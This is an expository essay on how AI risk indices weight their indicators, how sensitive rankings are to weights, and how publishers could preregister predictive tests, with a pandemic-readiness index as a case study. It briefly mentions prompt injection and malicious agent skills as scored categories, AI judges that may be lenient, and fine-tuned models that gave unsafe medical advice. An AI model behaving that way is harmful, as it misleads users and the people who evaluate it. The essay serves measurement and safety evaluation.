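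### Expert weights in three AI schemes

*CORTEX* gives its severity term, U, a weight of 0.35. The other weights are 0.15 each for the sensitivity of the context, the level of oversight and the risk left after safeguards, and 0.10 each for technical exposure and the environment. *CORTEX* describes these defaults as suitable for public-facing systems that are not safety-critical, and lets organisations set their own.

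Its main demonstration scores 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data, in a general-purpose assistant. Every group gets the same values for the five terms other than U: 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. After weighting, these terms add 0.4375 to every score, so the formula reduces to 0.4375 + 0.35U. The five terms carry nearly two thirds of the weight but have no effect on the ranking, which would be the same with any positive weight on U.

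The weights affect the labels. *CORTEX* calls a score of 0.70 or more "High", and 14 of the 29 groups reach it with the default weights. Only seven would if all six terms counted equally. With equal weights, no group could be "Critical", which requires 0.85, because the score stays below 0.79 even with the largest possible U.

*CORTEX* then runs simulations to show how uncertain the scores are. They vary likelihood, impact and the five other terms at random, but always use the default weights. For discriminatory outcomes, the top-ranked group, the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 0.011. Equal weights lower that group's score from 0.770 to 0.717, a drop of almost five standard deviations. The simulations therefore leave out uncertainty about the weights, which may be larger than the uncertainty they cover.

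The reported results also don't fit the formula. *CORTEX* reports that lowering the residual-risk term from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for poor monitoring by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs. The term has a weight of 0.15, so this change should lower the score by 0.0075. Readers should probably set aside the paper's findings on which terms matter most until someone reruns the simulations.

The Skill Agentic Risk Score is a simpler expert scheme. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, use it to rate skills for AI agents. An AI model acting as judge grades each skill from 0 to 3 on five questions, and the score is

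(2a + 1.5b + 1.5c + 2d + 2e) / 2.7

Here a is how easily someone can redirect the skill with text, b is how sensitive its data are, c is how hard its actions are to undo, d is how far harm can spread, and e is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others. The largest possible sum is 27, so dividing by 2.7 gives a scale from 0 to 10. A skill that searches a mailbox and deletes messages might get grades of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, for a score of 7.2.

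Hossain and colleagues call the weights "a design choice, not a fitted parameter". They give a, d and e more weight partly because ordinary code scanners miss these dangers, and partly because they consider these dangers the most directly responsible for harm by agents. Data on outcomes could refute the second reason. The first reason concerns what the score adds to existing tools, so it could be correct even if a, d and e predicted harm no better than b and c.

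Hossain and colleagues checked their weights by comparing them with equal weights in two cases. An average profile of skills that can corrupt an agent's memory scored 6.65 with their weights and 6.59 with equal ones, and a skill for controlling Windows scored 8.0 with both. Small differences were to be expected, because weights of 2 and 1.5 are close to equal. Switching to equal weights can't change any score by more than 0.67 points.

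*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test of its vetting system on 100 labelled skills, 78 confirmed as malicious and 22 harmless. The system flagged all the malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. But the verdict comes from the AI judge, which considers all the evidence together, so this success does not test the formula.

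Comparing the published averages would not test the weights either. On each of the five questions, harmless skills have a lower average grade than every category of malicious skill. Any non-negative weights would therefore give harmless skills a lower average score than every malicious category. To test the weights, the team would need to find pairs of individual skills whose order changes with the weights.

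The choice of AI judge affects the scores far more than the choice of weights. Changing to equal weights moves the average score of each malicious category by less than 0.1. When Hossain and colleagues tried four AI judges on the same skills, the average risk score ranged from 1.74 to 5.57, and the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve AI companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. The areas count equally, and within each area the team used its own expert judgment to weight the criteria by their importance for effective risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%.

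"Importance for effective risk management" is partly a prediction. If the weights are right, companies that score well on the heavily weighted criteria should handle dangerous situations better. Stelling and colleagues have no record of such situations to compare with the scores. They assess whether a company has made a commitment, and acknowledge that a company could satisfy a criterion with a poorly designed process or a commitment it doesn't keep.

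### When rough weights do as well as fitted ones

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the best-known defence of simple weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared human judgement with several kinds of weighted sum in cases where the outcome was known. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcome in three of his examples.

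| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all three examples and better than the fitted weights in two. Fitted weights did best for the patients, the example with by far the most cases to fit. Random weights also did at least as well as the judges, but Dawes randomised only the size of each weight and kept the sign that made each predictor point in the right direction.

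A short calculation shows when weights matter little. Suppose that an index has k indicators with the same spread, and that every pair has the same correlation r. If S is the sum of the squared weights, the correlation between the weighted index and an equally weighted one is

√[(r + (1 − r)/k) / (r + (1 − r)S)]

With three indicators and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, S is 0.38. If r is 0.8, the two indices correlate at 0.995, so the choice between them matters little. The correlation falls to 0.94 if the indicators are uncorrelated, and to 0.83 if r is −0.3.

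AI capability tests are close to the first case. If every pair of Zhu's twelve benchmarks had the average correlation of 0.79, a builder could give one benchmark half the weight and divide the rest equally among the other eleven, and the index would still correlate with a plain average at about 0.98. Weights become important when an index adds a measure on which models tend to do worse as they do better on another. For example, a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

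Dawes's results are less reassuring about AI risk than they seem. The people in his examples knew which predictors to use and whether a higher value was good or bad, and he had outcomes to compare with the predictions. The builder of an AI risk index may not know whether a higher value means more risk or less. A more capable model might do more harm because it can help attackers, or less because it follows safety instructions better. If the builder gets the direction wrong, equal weights make the prediction worse.

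### How much an indicator moves the index

An indicator's *effective influence* is how much it moves the index. This depends on its weight, how widely its scores vary, and which other indicators vary with it. The five constant terms in *CORTEX* are an extreme case, because they carry 65% of the weight but don't affect the ranking.

A Future of Life Institute score sheet shows how the spread of scores changes a criterion's influence, even when weights are equal. Classifying known risks and modelling how risks lead to harm each count for 10% of a company's overall score. Five companies scored between 13% and 30% on classification, but between 1% and 69% on modelling. Classification can therefore account for a gap of at most 1.7 points between two of these companies' overall scores, and modelling for at most 6.8. Meta scored highest for identifying risks, even though it tied for last on classification.

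The sheet nests weights inside other weights, so some criteria count for very little. For example, the criterion on whether outside experts have the right expertise to find unknown hazards gets 33% of 30% of 20% of 25%, or about 0.5% of the total. All five companies scored zero on it, so it currently has no influence.

EuroSafeAI's dashboard gives rewritten prompts and simulated scenarios equal weight in its average. Across the 18 models in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, the standard deviation of scores is 9.6 points for the rewritten prompts and 17.2 for the scenarios. The scenarios therefore account for about 65% of the variation in the average, although they have half the weight. Qwen 3.7 Flash scores one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on rewritten prompts but 24 points lower on scenarios, which leaves it 11 points behind overall.

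Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli proposed a way to measure influence in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013). For each indicator x, they calculate

Var(E[I | x]) / Var(I)

The numerator is the variance of the average index value across levels of the indicator x, and the denominator is the variance of the index. If the relation is a straight line, the ratio is the squared correlation between the indicator and the index.

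In the earlier example, two of the three tests correlate at 0.9 and the third is unrelated to them. If all three have the same spread and equal weights, the influence is 0.75 for each of the similar tests and 0.21 for the third. These add up to more than 1 because the similar tests share much of their influence. To give all three tests the same influence, the builder would have to put about 49% of the weight on the third and 26% on each of the others.

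Paruolo and his colleagues applied their measure to five composite indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings. In many cases an indicator's influence was very different from its stated importance. Sometimes no set of non-negative weights could have produced the stated importance, because of the correlations between indicators.

This is a serious problem for AI risk indices because many tests vary with general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) summarised the capability of dozens of language models with a principal component and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

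The direction of these correlations also matters in a composite. More capable models tend to know more about dangerous subjects, which raises their risk, and to do better on some tests of truthfulness, which lowers it. If an index includes both kinds of test, the effects of capability can partly cancel out, and the result depends on how the builder weights the tests.

Later evidence, such as the separate factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, suggests that capability alone doesn't explain safety behaviour. A newer model can also score as less safe than its predecessor, as two pairs on EuroSafeAI's dashboard show. Grok 4.3 has an average safety score of 81.3 and Grok 4.5 has 77.4, while GLM 5 has 82.9 and GLM 5.2 has 79.7.

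### Trying many sets of weights

A builder can measure how much the weights matter with a *sensitivity analysis*. The builder draws many sets of weights at random, recomputes the index with each set and records every model's rank. Three draws for the invented models P, Q and R look like this.

| Weights (cyber, biology, deception) | P | Q | R | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 43.0 | 58.0 | 24.5 | Q, P, R |
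| 0.55, 0.15, 0.30 | 60.5 | 47.5 | 26.3 | P, Q, R |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 25.8 | Q, P, R |

With thousands of draws spread evenly over all possible weights, Q ranks first about 60% of the time and P about 40%. R is always last because P and Q both dominate it. An honest report would give P and Q each a range of first to second, and R a fixed rank of third.

The range of weights affects the result. If the builder keeps each weight within ten percentage points of one third, P ranks first in only about 22% of cases. The range should reflect how much experts disagree, and the builder should choose it before seeing the ranks.

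To sample evenly from all possible sets of three weights, the builder can draw three numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum. Doing the same with numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 produces too many sets close to equal weights, which makes the ranking look more stable than it is.

EuroSafeAI's formula, s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, has only one weight, so testing it doesn't require random draws. A higher result means a safer model. Suppose model A has a safety score (s) of 90 and a capability (c) of 60, while model B has 70 and 20.

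| w | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 74.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |

A and B score the same when (90/70)^(1−w) = (80/40)^w. Taking logarithms gives w = ln(90/70) / (ln(90/70) + ln 2), or about 0.27. A leads below that value and B leads above it. A reader who gives capability a weight of at most 0.25 can therefore say that A ranks as safer, but a reader with no view on w can't say which model is safer. In EuroSafeAI's survey, 15 of the 21 users agreed that the dashboard encouraged them to try other settings.

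The same method works on published scores. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic leads OpenAI on treating risks and on governance, but trails on identifying and analysing them. Across all possible weightings of the four areas, Anthropic ranks above OpenAI in about 57% of cases. One of the two always comes first because, for every other company, at least one of them scores higher in all four areas. So "Anthropic and OpenAI lead" is a much safer summary than "Anthropic leads".

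### Stable rankings that may still be wrong

A sensitivity analysis changes the weights but keeps the indicators, so it can't show what the indicators miss. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Meta stays ahead in about 70% of weightings of the four areas. AI Lab Watch, another group that rates AI companies, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group measures. Their own ratings cover only written commitments, while others also count safety research and the reports companies publish about their models.

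Errors in the scores can also affect the ranking whichever weights are used. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest score on both the rewritten prompts and the scenarios on EuroSafeAI's dashboard, so it comes first however the two are weighted. But the same two AI judges grade many of the answers in both parts. If the judges were lenient towards a certain style of answer, a model that used that style could lead under every weighting without being any safer.

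The three invented tests also leave out safeguards, so R could do the most harm in use even though every weighting ranks it last.

This gives a stable ranking some value as a test. If P turns out to do more harm than Q, the publisher can make the index match that result by raising the cyber weight from one third to 0.4 and lowering the other two to 0.3. If R does more harm than either, no set of non-negative weights will make the index match. The publisher would have to change the indicators, the scales or the scores, and readers would be much more likely to notice that than a small change in the weights.

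## Writing down the test before the outcomes are known

An index with fixed weights can be tested only if its publisher also writes down, before the outcomes are known, what the scores should predict. Suppose the laboratory that tested P, Q and R publishes its indicators, scales, formula and equal weights, and promises never to change them. Q continues to score slightly higher than P, but a year later people have used P in more break-ins than Q. Without a written prediction, the laboratory can reply that it never meant break-ins, that it meant harm per hour of use, or that the index looks five years ahead.

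We cannot fill this gap by assuming that a higher test score means more harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that capability tests measure what a model can do, so their results cannot express risk on their own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe language models that researchers fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so an index built from those benchmarks would have rated the models alike before and after fine-tuning.

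### What the publisher has to record

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a template for recording a predictive test in advance. Before fitting a model, the researcher writes down the outcome, the predictors, the test data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before looking at the test data, the researcher adds the details of the finished model and declares whether anyone has already seen those data. The publisher of an AI risk index can follow the same template, with some extra entries.

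The record should identify the exact version of the index and the data behind it. Providers can change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to file exact model identifiers, dates of access and the full text of prompts. Such details can change the result. Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The publisher should also file the scores themselves, so that nobody has to rely on a later recalculation.

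The unit of comparison can be a model, a product or a company. The choice matters because two versions of one model can behave differently, as happened with the warm models. If the index rates models but investigators record incidents by product, the publisher has to say which products count towards which model.

The outcome needs a precise definition, because "a cyberattack assisted by AI" could include a fraudulent email whose grammar someone corrected with a chatbot. Any definition will leave doubtful cases, and they should be decided by someone who doesn't work for the index's publisher and doesn't know the scores. The time window needs a start, an end and a deadline for late reports, because victims may discover a break-in months after it happened.

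Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could have occurred. If investigators link 40 break-ins to P over 10 million hours of use and 30 to Q over 5 million, P has more break-ins but Q has the higher rate, at six per million hours against four. The publisher could reasonably compare counts or rates, but has to choose one beforehand. It also has to obtain the usage figures. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers disclose little about usage, and that much of what is known comes from surveys and voluntary reports.

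The choice of statistic can make a modest result look impressive. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will reach ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, but so can someone who always answers "no", because few posts reach ten shares. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation.

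A baseline guards against this kind of empty success. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecasts how often models in the GPT-5 series will misbehave in real use. One of its baselines assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. Equal weights are also an obvious baseline for an index with elaborate weights, because they did so well in Dawes's examples.

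Finally, the publisher has to name the result that would count as failure, and say what it will do if that result occurs.

### A specimen statement

An invented laboratory might file the following statement for a cyber-risk index.

| Entry | Text filed on 15 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among AI coding agents, a higher score on Cyber Index 1.0 goes with more confirmed break-ins per hour of use. |
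| Index | 0.5 × exploit writing + 0.3 × network intrusion + 0.2 × compliance with hacking requests, each measured as a percentage. The filed archive holds the test questions, model identifiers, test dates and scores. |
| Units | 46 agents on public sale, no two built on the same model, sorted at random into 23 pairs. The archive names the higher-scoring agent in each pair. |
| Outcome | A case in which someone used the agent to enter a computer system without permission. Three outside investigators, who do not know the scores, decide by majority. |
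| Window | Cases that occur between 1 February 2027 and 31 January 2028 and reach the investigators by 30 April 2028. |
| Exposure | Cases per million hours of use. Hours come from the providers' logs, which an outside auditor checks. |
| Statistic | The number of pairs in which the higher-scoring agent has the higher rate. Equal rates count as a wrong prediction, and so do missing data. |
| Baseline | The same count for a ranking of the 46 agents by general capability, also in the archive. |
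| Failure | 15 or fewer correct pairs, or no more correct pairs than the baseline. The laboratory then withdraws the claim and says so beside every published score. |
| New safeguards | If a provider adds a safeguard during the window, the pair stays in the main count. A second count leaves it out. |

The rule counts equal rates and missing data against the laboratory, so the laboratory gains nothing by losing an unfavorable record. But if break-ins are so rare that most agents have none, most pairs will be tied at zero and the index will fail even if it measures the underlying danger correctly. The laboratory should estimate the number of break-ins before filing and choose a more common outcome if it expects too few.

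The statement tests only one claim, so if the index passes, nobody has learned whether it predicts fraud or accidents.

### Three statistics and what they miss

The specimen's count of correct pairs is closely related to a rank correlation. When there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 75% correct corresponds to a τ of 0.5. Spearman's version is

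ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's rank on the index and its rank on harm. If the index orders the three invented models Q, P, R and the harm record orders them P, Q, R, then τ is 0.33 and ρ is 0.5. The publisher therefore has to say which one it will report.

Both coefficients ignore the size of the differences. P and Q might have 10.1 and 10 break-ins per million hours, or 100 and 1, and the correlation would be the same. The coefficients also give no extra importance to the top of the ranking, although mistaking the most dangerous model for an average one is much worse than swapping two harmless ones.

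If the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether an agent had any break-in, the usual statistic is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen unit with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen unit without it, with ties counting as half. An uninformative index has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if a publisher's probabilities are all ten times too high. It also counts an agent with one break-in the same as an agent with fifty.

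The Brier score does check the probabilities. If pᵢ is the forecast probability for unit i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

Brier score = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and lower is better. An index on a scale from 0 to 100 has no Brier score until someone turns its points into probabilities. The publisher has to file the formula for doing so along with the weights, because a formula fitted to the outcomes afterwards will match them whether or not the index could have predicted them.

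For rare events, the Brier score can make a useful index look almost worthless. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 deployments lead to a break-in. An index forecasts an 8% risk for 100 of the deployments and 0.22% for the other 900. Eight of the ten break-ins occur in the high-risk group, and the index has an AUC of 0.85. Yet its Brier score is 0.0094, only slightly better than the 0.0099 from forecasting 1% for every deployment.

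*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If a forecast of 10 cases per million is off by a factor of five, the real rate is 2 or 50 per million. That may be accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to rank two similar models. A ratio has no meaning if one of the rates is zero, so the paper calculates each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of cases found in N conversations. Such adjustments also belong in the filed plan, since they can change the ratio a great deal when K is small.

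### How many pairs a test needs

The specimen's 23 pairs come from a calculation. The laboratory wants to distinguish an index that orders 75% of pairs correctly from one that orders 50% correctly, as a coin would. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a useless index and wants an 80% chance of passing a good one. An approximate formula for the number of independent pairs is

n = [(1.645√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842√(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.75 − 0.5)]²

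The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The result is 22.5, which rounds up to 23. An exact calculation confirms this number. A useless index has a 4.7% chance of getting at least 16 of the 23 pairs right, and an index that is right 75% of the time has an 80.4% chance. The better index will therefore still fail about one time in five, and a laboratory that promises to withdraw its claim after a failure accepts that risk.

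Weaker indices need much larger tests. If the true share is 65%, the same formula gives 67 pairs.

The pairs also have to be independent, so each unit can appear in only one pair, and 23 pairs require 46 units. Few AI indices cover that many. EuroSafeAI's 18 models make nine pairs, and at least eight would have to be right to pass at the 5% level. An index that was right 75% of the time would have only a 30% chance of passing. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index make only four pairs. Random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen, so even a perfect result would not pass. The 57 biological tools rated by RAND and CLTR make 28 pairs, which would be enough.

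A publisher with few models can use every possible pair, which wastes less information than leaving most of them out, as long as the test allows for pairs that share a model. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if the index badly misjudges one model, up to nine pairs will be wrong for the same reason. If the pairs were treated as independent, 29 correct pairs would seem to be enough to pass, yet a useless index would get at least 29 right about 15% of the time. The standard test for Kendall's τ allows for the overlap and requires 33 correct pairs.

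Showing that an index beats a baseline is harder than showing that it beats chance, because only the pairs that the two rankings order differently can favour one over the other. Suppose the cyber index and the capability ranking disagree on six of the 23 pairs. The index would have to be right on all six to pass a 5% test, because coin flips would get at least five of the six right about 11% of the time. The specimen requires only that the index get more pairs right than the baseline. This is a weak requirement, but with 23 pairs an index would usually be unable to meet a stricter one.

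### Harms too rare to count

One objection is that nobody should wait for a catastrophe to test an index meant to help prevent one. The wait would also be long. If a harm has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 deployments without the harm, its chance per deployment could still be 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million deployments without the harm.

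The rule assumes that observers notice every case and that the chance stays the same. If they would notice only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. A constant chance is especially doubtful for AI, because this year's models differ from last year's. Even if nothing had changed, ten years without a catastrophe would leave an upper bound of about 26% a year. If two models both have clean records, their records are not enough to tell which is more dangerous.

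The usual way around this is to test the index on more frequent events that might precede a catastrophe. A cyber index could be tested on small break-ins, and a biological index on attempts in live use that get past a model's safeguards. Such tests can show within a year that an index has no predictive value for ordinary misuse.

However, an index that works for small harms may not work for large ones. Careless amateurs may cause most small break-ins, while a disaster might require a skilled group that uses different models for different tasks. An index could rank models correctly by the risk from amateurs but wrongly by the risk from experts. A publisher that uses intermediate outcomes should say which part of the path to disaster those outcomes cover. Ziosi and colleagues mention expert judgement as a possible source of estimates for the part with no record, but add that its proper use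 and limits in frontier AI remain underexplored.

Governments also can't put off every decision until such tests are complete. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. A regulator can reasonably act on an untested index if the possible harm is severe and the precaution imposes little burden. That is a reason to start the test early and to label the index as untested until the test is complete.

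### Warnings that prevent the harm

If a warning works, the harm it predicted may never happen, and the index will look wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no such attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the models may never have been dangerous enough to matter.

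The publisher can record who responded to the warning, when and how. Suppose 20 agents have high cyber scores and 20 have low ones. After the scores come out, the providers of 12 high-scoring agents add a safeguard.

| Group | Agents | Agents with a break-in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, new safeguard | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| High score, no change | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Low score, no change | 20 | 3 | 15% |

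Overall, the high-scoring agents had a break-in rate only a little higher than the low-scoring ones, at 25% against 15%. Among agents whose providers changed nothing, the rates were 50% and 15%, as the index predicted. With so few agents, though, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 8% of the time. The comparison also has a bias that more data would not remove. Providers that respond to warnings are probably more careful in other ways, so the eight that did nothing may have had more break-ins regardless of their agents' scores.

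When providers have to introduce a safeguard gradually, a better design is to choose at random which customers get it first and compare them with those still waiting. Investigators can also count attempted break-ins as well as successful ones, because attacks that a safeguard blocks may still appear in the logs. A laboratory could even keep the scores sealed until the year is over, so that nobody can respond to them. This would be the cleanest test and might be acceptable for minor harms, but for serious harms it would withhold a warning from people who could have acted on it.

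Publishers can also abuse this argument. They can say that the index was right if harm follows a high score, and that someone must have heeded the warning if it doesn't, so no result could count against the index. The specimen prevents this by defining the relevant response in advance and keeping every pair in the main count. The laboratory can report the second count beside the main count, but cannot replace the main count with it.

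### Outcomes that are already in the index

A record of past harm is the only indicator that measures harm directly, but including it in an index creates the kind of overlap that the OECD warns of with GDP. This overlap can greatly raise the index's correlation with harm. Suppose an index is the plain average of a capability score and the number of incidents in 2026, both scaled to have the same spread, and the two are unrelated. The index will correlate with the 2026 incidents at 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though the capability score contributes nothing to that correlation.

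Separating the periods solves most of this problem. The index can include incidents from 2026 if the outcome consists only of new incidents from 2027. The baseline then has to be the 2026 count alone, because products with many incidents in one year will probably have many in the next. If the full index predicts the 2027 incidents no better than that count does, the other indicators have not improved the prediction.

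Less visible overlaps between the index and the outcomes can remain. Hofman and colleagues include them under "leakage", where information about the outcome gets into the predictors. An expert who raises a model's severity rating after reading about an attack has put that attack into the index, even if the formula contains no incident count. Investigators who know the scores may also search more thoroughly for break-ins by high-scoring agents, and so find more, which is why the specimen withholds the scores from investigators.

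The same tool may also produce both the forecast and the recorded outcome. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an AI grader labels misbehaviour in both simulated and real conversations, which makes the two rates comparable. But if the grader misses some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss it in both sets, and the forecast will match the recorded outcome even though both are wrong. Human checks on a sample of the real conversations would reveal the problem.

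### What preregistration has and has not achieved

*Preregistration* means filing hypotheses and methods before the results are known. Evidence for its value comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none registered in advance, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered in advance, only two did. Yet 12 of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so without a declared main outcome, researchers could have reported almost half of them as successes.

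The comparison does not prove that registration caused the fall, because other changes around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin checked one rival explanation, that newer trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, and found that placebo use had hardly changed. The 12 trials are still a clear warning for index publishers, because a laboratory that records break-ins, frauds and service failures without choosing one in advance as the test has three chances to announce a success.

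Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies did not report fewer positive results, although they had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size needed. Earlier comparisons had found a difference, as van den Akker and colleagues acknowledge. One of them looked at registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish whatever they find. In that comparison, 44% of registered reports had a positive result, against 96% of ordinary papers.

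The amount of detail in the plan may explain part of the disagreement. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. It found no evidence that preregistration alone made researchers less likely to adjust an analysis until it gave a significant result. When researchers also filed a detailed analysis plan, the evidence was consistent with a reduction. An index publisher that registers only the sentence "our index predicts cyber risk" can therefore expect little credit for it.

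Even a detailed plan works only if people keep to it and readers compare it with the results. More than two thirds of the preregistered sports science studies in *The Uptake of Preregistration* contained a hypothesis that was missing from the registration. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* reports that departures from plans are also very common in clinical trials. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their template, and several needed reminders to commit to one method. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the students described steps that involved going back to the test data.

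Preregistration also fails if the publisher can hide the indices that failed. A publisher that files 20 useless indices has a 62% chance that at least one will pass a test like the specimen's. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a plan. For an index, the registry should be public and keep every filing by the same publisher visible.

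According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues did not require preregistration, but some AI researchers have begun to write predictions down. *BMMS* (2026), which measures how well language models comply with written policies, predicted how much of each legal text would pass its filter. It predicted 10 to 25% for Colorado's AI law, and the result was 22.6%. For a provision of the EU's AI Act, the result was about two thirds of the lowest predicted value, and *BMMS* reports this miss as a finding. The predictions were in the project's own code before the runs, which *BMMS* acknowledges is weaker than a timestamped record that outsiders can verify.

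Such a record is easy to make, even for an index whose test questions must stay secret. The publisher can post a cryptographic hash of the archive, a short code calculated from the files, in a public registry. An auditor who is later shown the files can recalculate the code, which will not match the posted one if anyone has changed a weight, a score or a question.

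## Fixed weights that have been compared with outcomes

Researchers have compared the scores of three indices from outside AI with later harm. The Global Health Security Index ranked countries on their readiness for epidemics a few months before COVID-19. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws, some of which attackers later exploit. A warning system for currency crises had its first large test in 1997, when several Asian currencies collapsed. None of their makers specified in advance what result would count as failure, and researchers still disagree about what some of the tests showed.

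### A ranking published just before a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The world average was about 40.

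A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries designed the framework, which sorts 34 indicators into six categories. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the category scores for 36 countries. These scores imply weights of about 19% each for detection and response, 17% for the health system, 16% each for prevention and compliance with international norms, and 13% for the "risk environment", which covers conditions such as government effectiveness and inequality.

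Abbey and colleagues compared the index with the state of the pandemic on 15 May 2020 in 36 OECD members. They ranked the countries on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and recoveries as a share of cases, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first on this average, although it had tied for 35th in the world on the index. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third on the index, came last. The rank correlation was −0.41, so countries the index rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

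Some of the data are plainly wrong. New Zealand's recovery rate is 124%, and the United Kingdom's is below 1%, presumably because it hardly reported recoveries. Testing is also part of a country's response, so it is an odd measure of harm. But these faults don't explain the result, because ranking the same 36 countries by deaths per million alone gives a correlation of −0.40.

Abbey and colleagues suggest that prevention and detection should perhaps get more weight. This would have made the index worse at comparing the United States with New Zealand, the comparison that troubled them most. The United States led New Zealand by 28 points on prevention and 61 on detection, but by only one point on risk environment, so extra weight on prevention and detection would have widened its lead. No non-negative weights on the six categories could have put New Zealand ahead, because the United States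 scored higher on all six. The United States also scored higher on all six than South Korea, Lithuania, Slovakia and Latvia, which ranked third to sixth on the outcome. The category weights were therefore not the main reason for any failure of the index in May 2020.

The end date of the comparison mattered more. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have higher death rates (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 the correlation was negative (r = −0.55). With the same scores, a publisher would have had to report a failure if its filed window ended in May 2020, but could have claimed a success if it ended in July 2021.

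### Changing the outcome instead of the weights

Counting deaths worldwide is harder than counting them within Europe. A country with good laboratories finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it can look worse than a country that misses most of them. Well-prepared countries also look bad because they tend to be rich and have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for dying of the disease.

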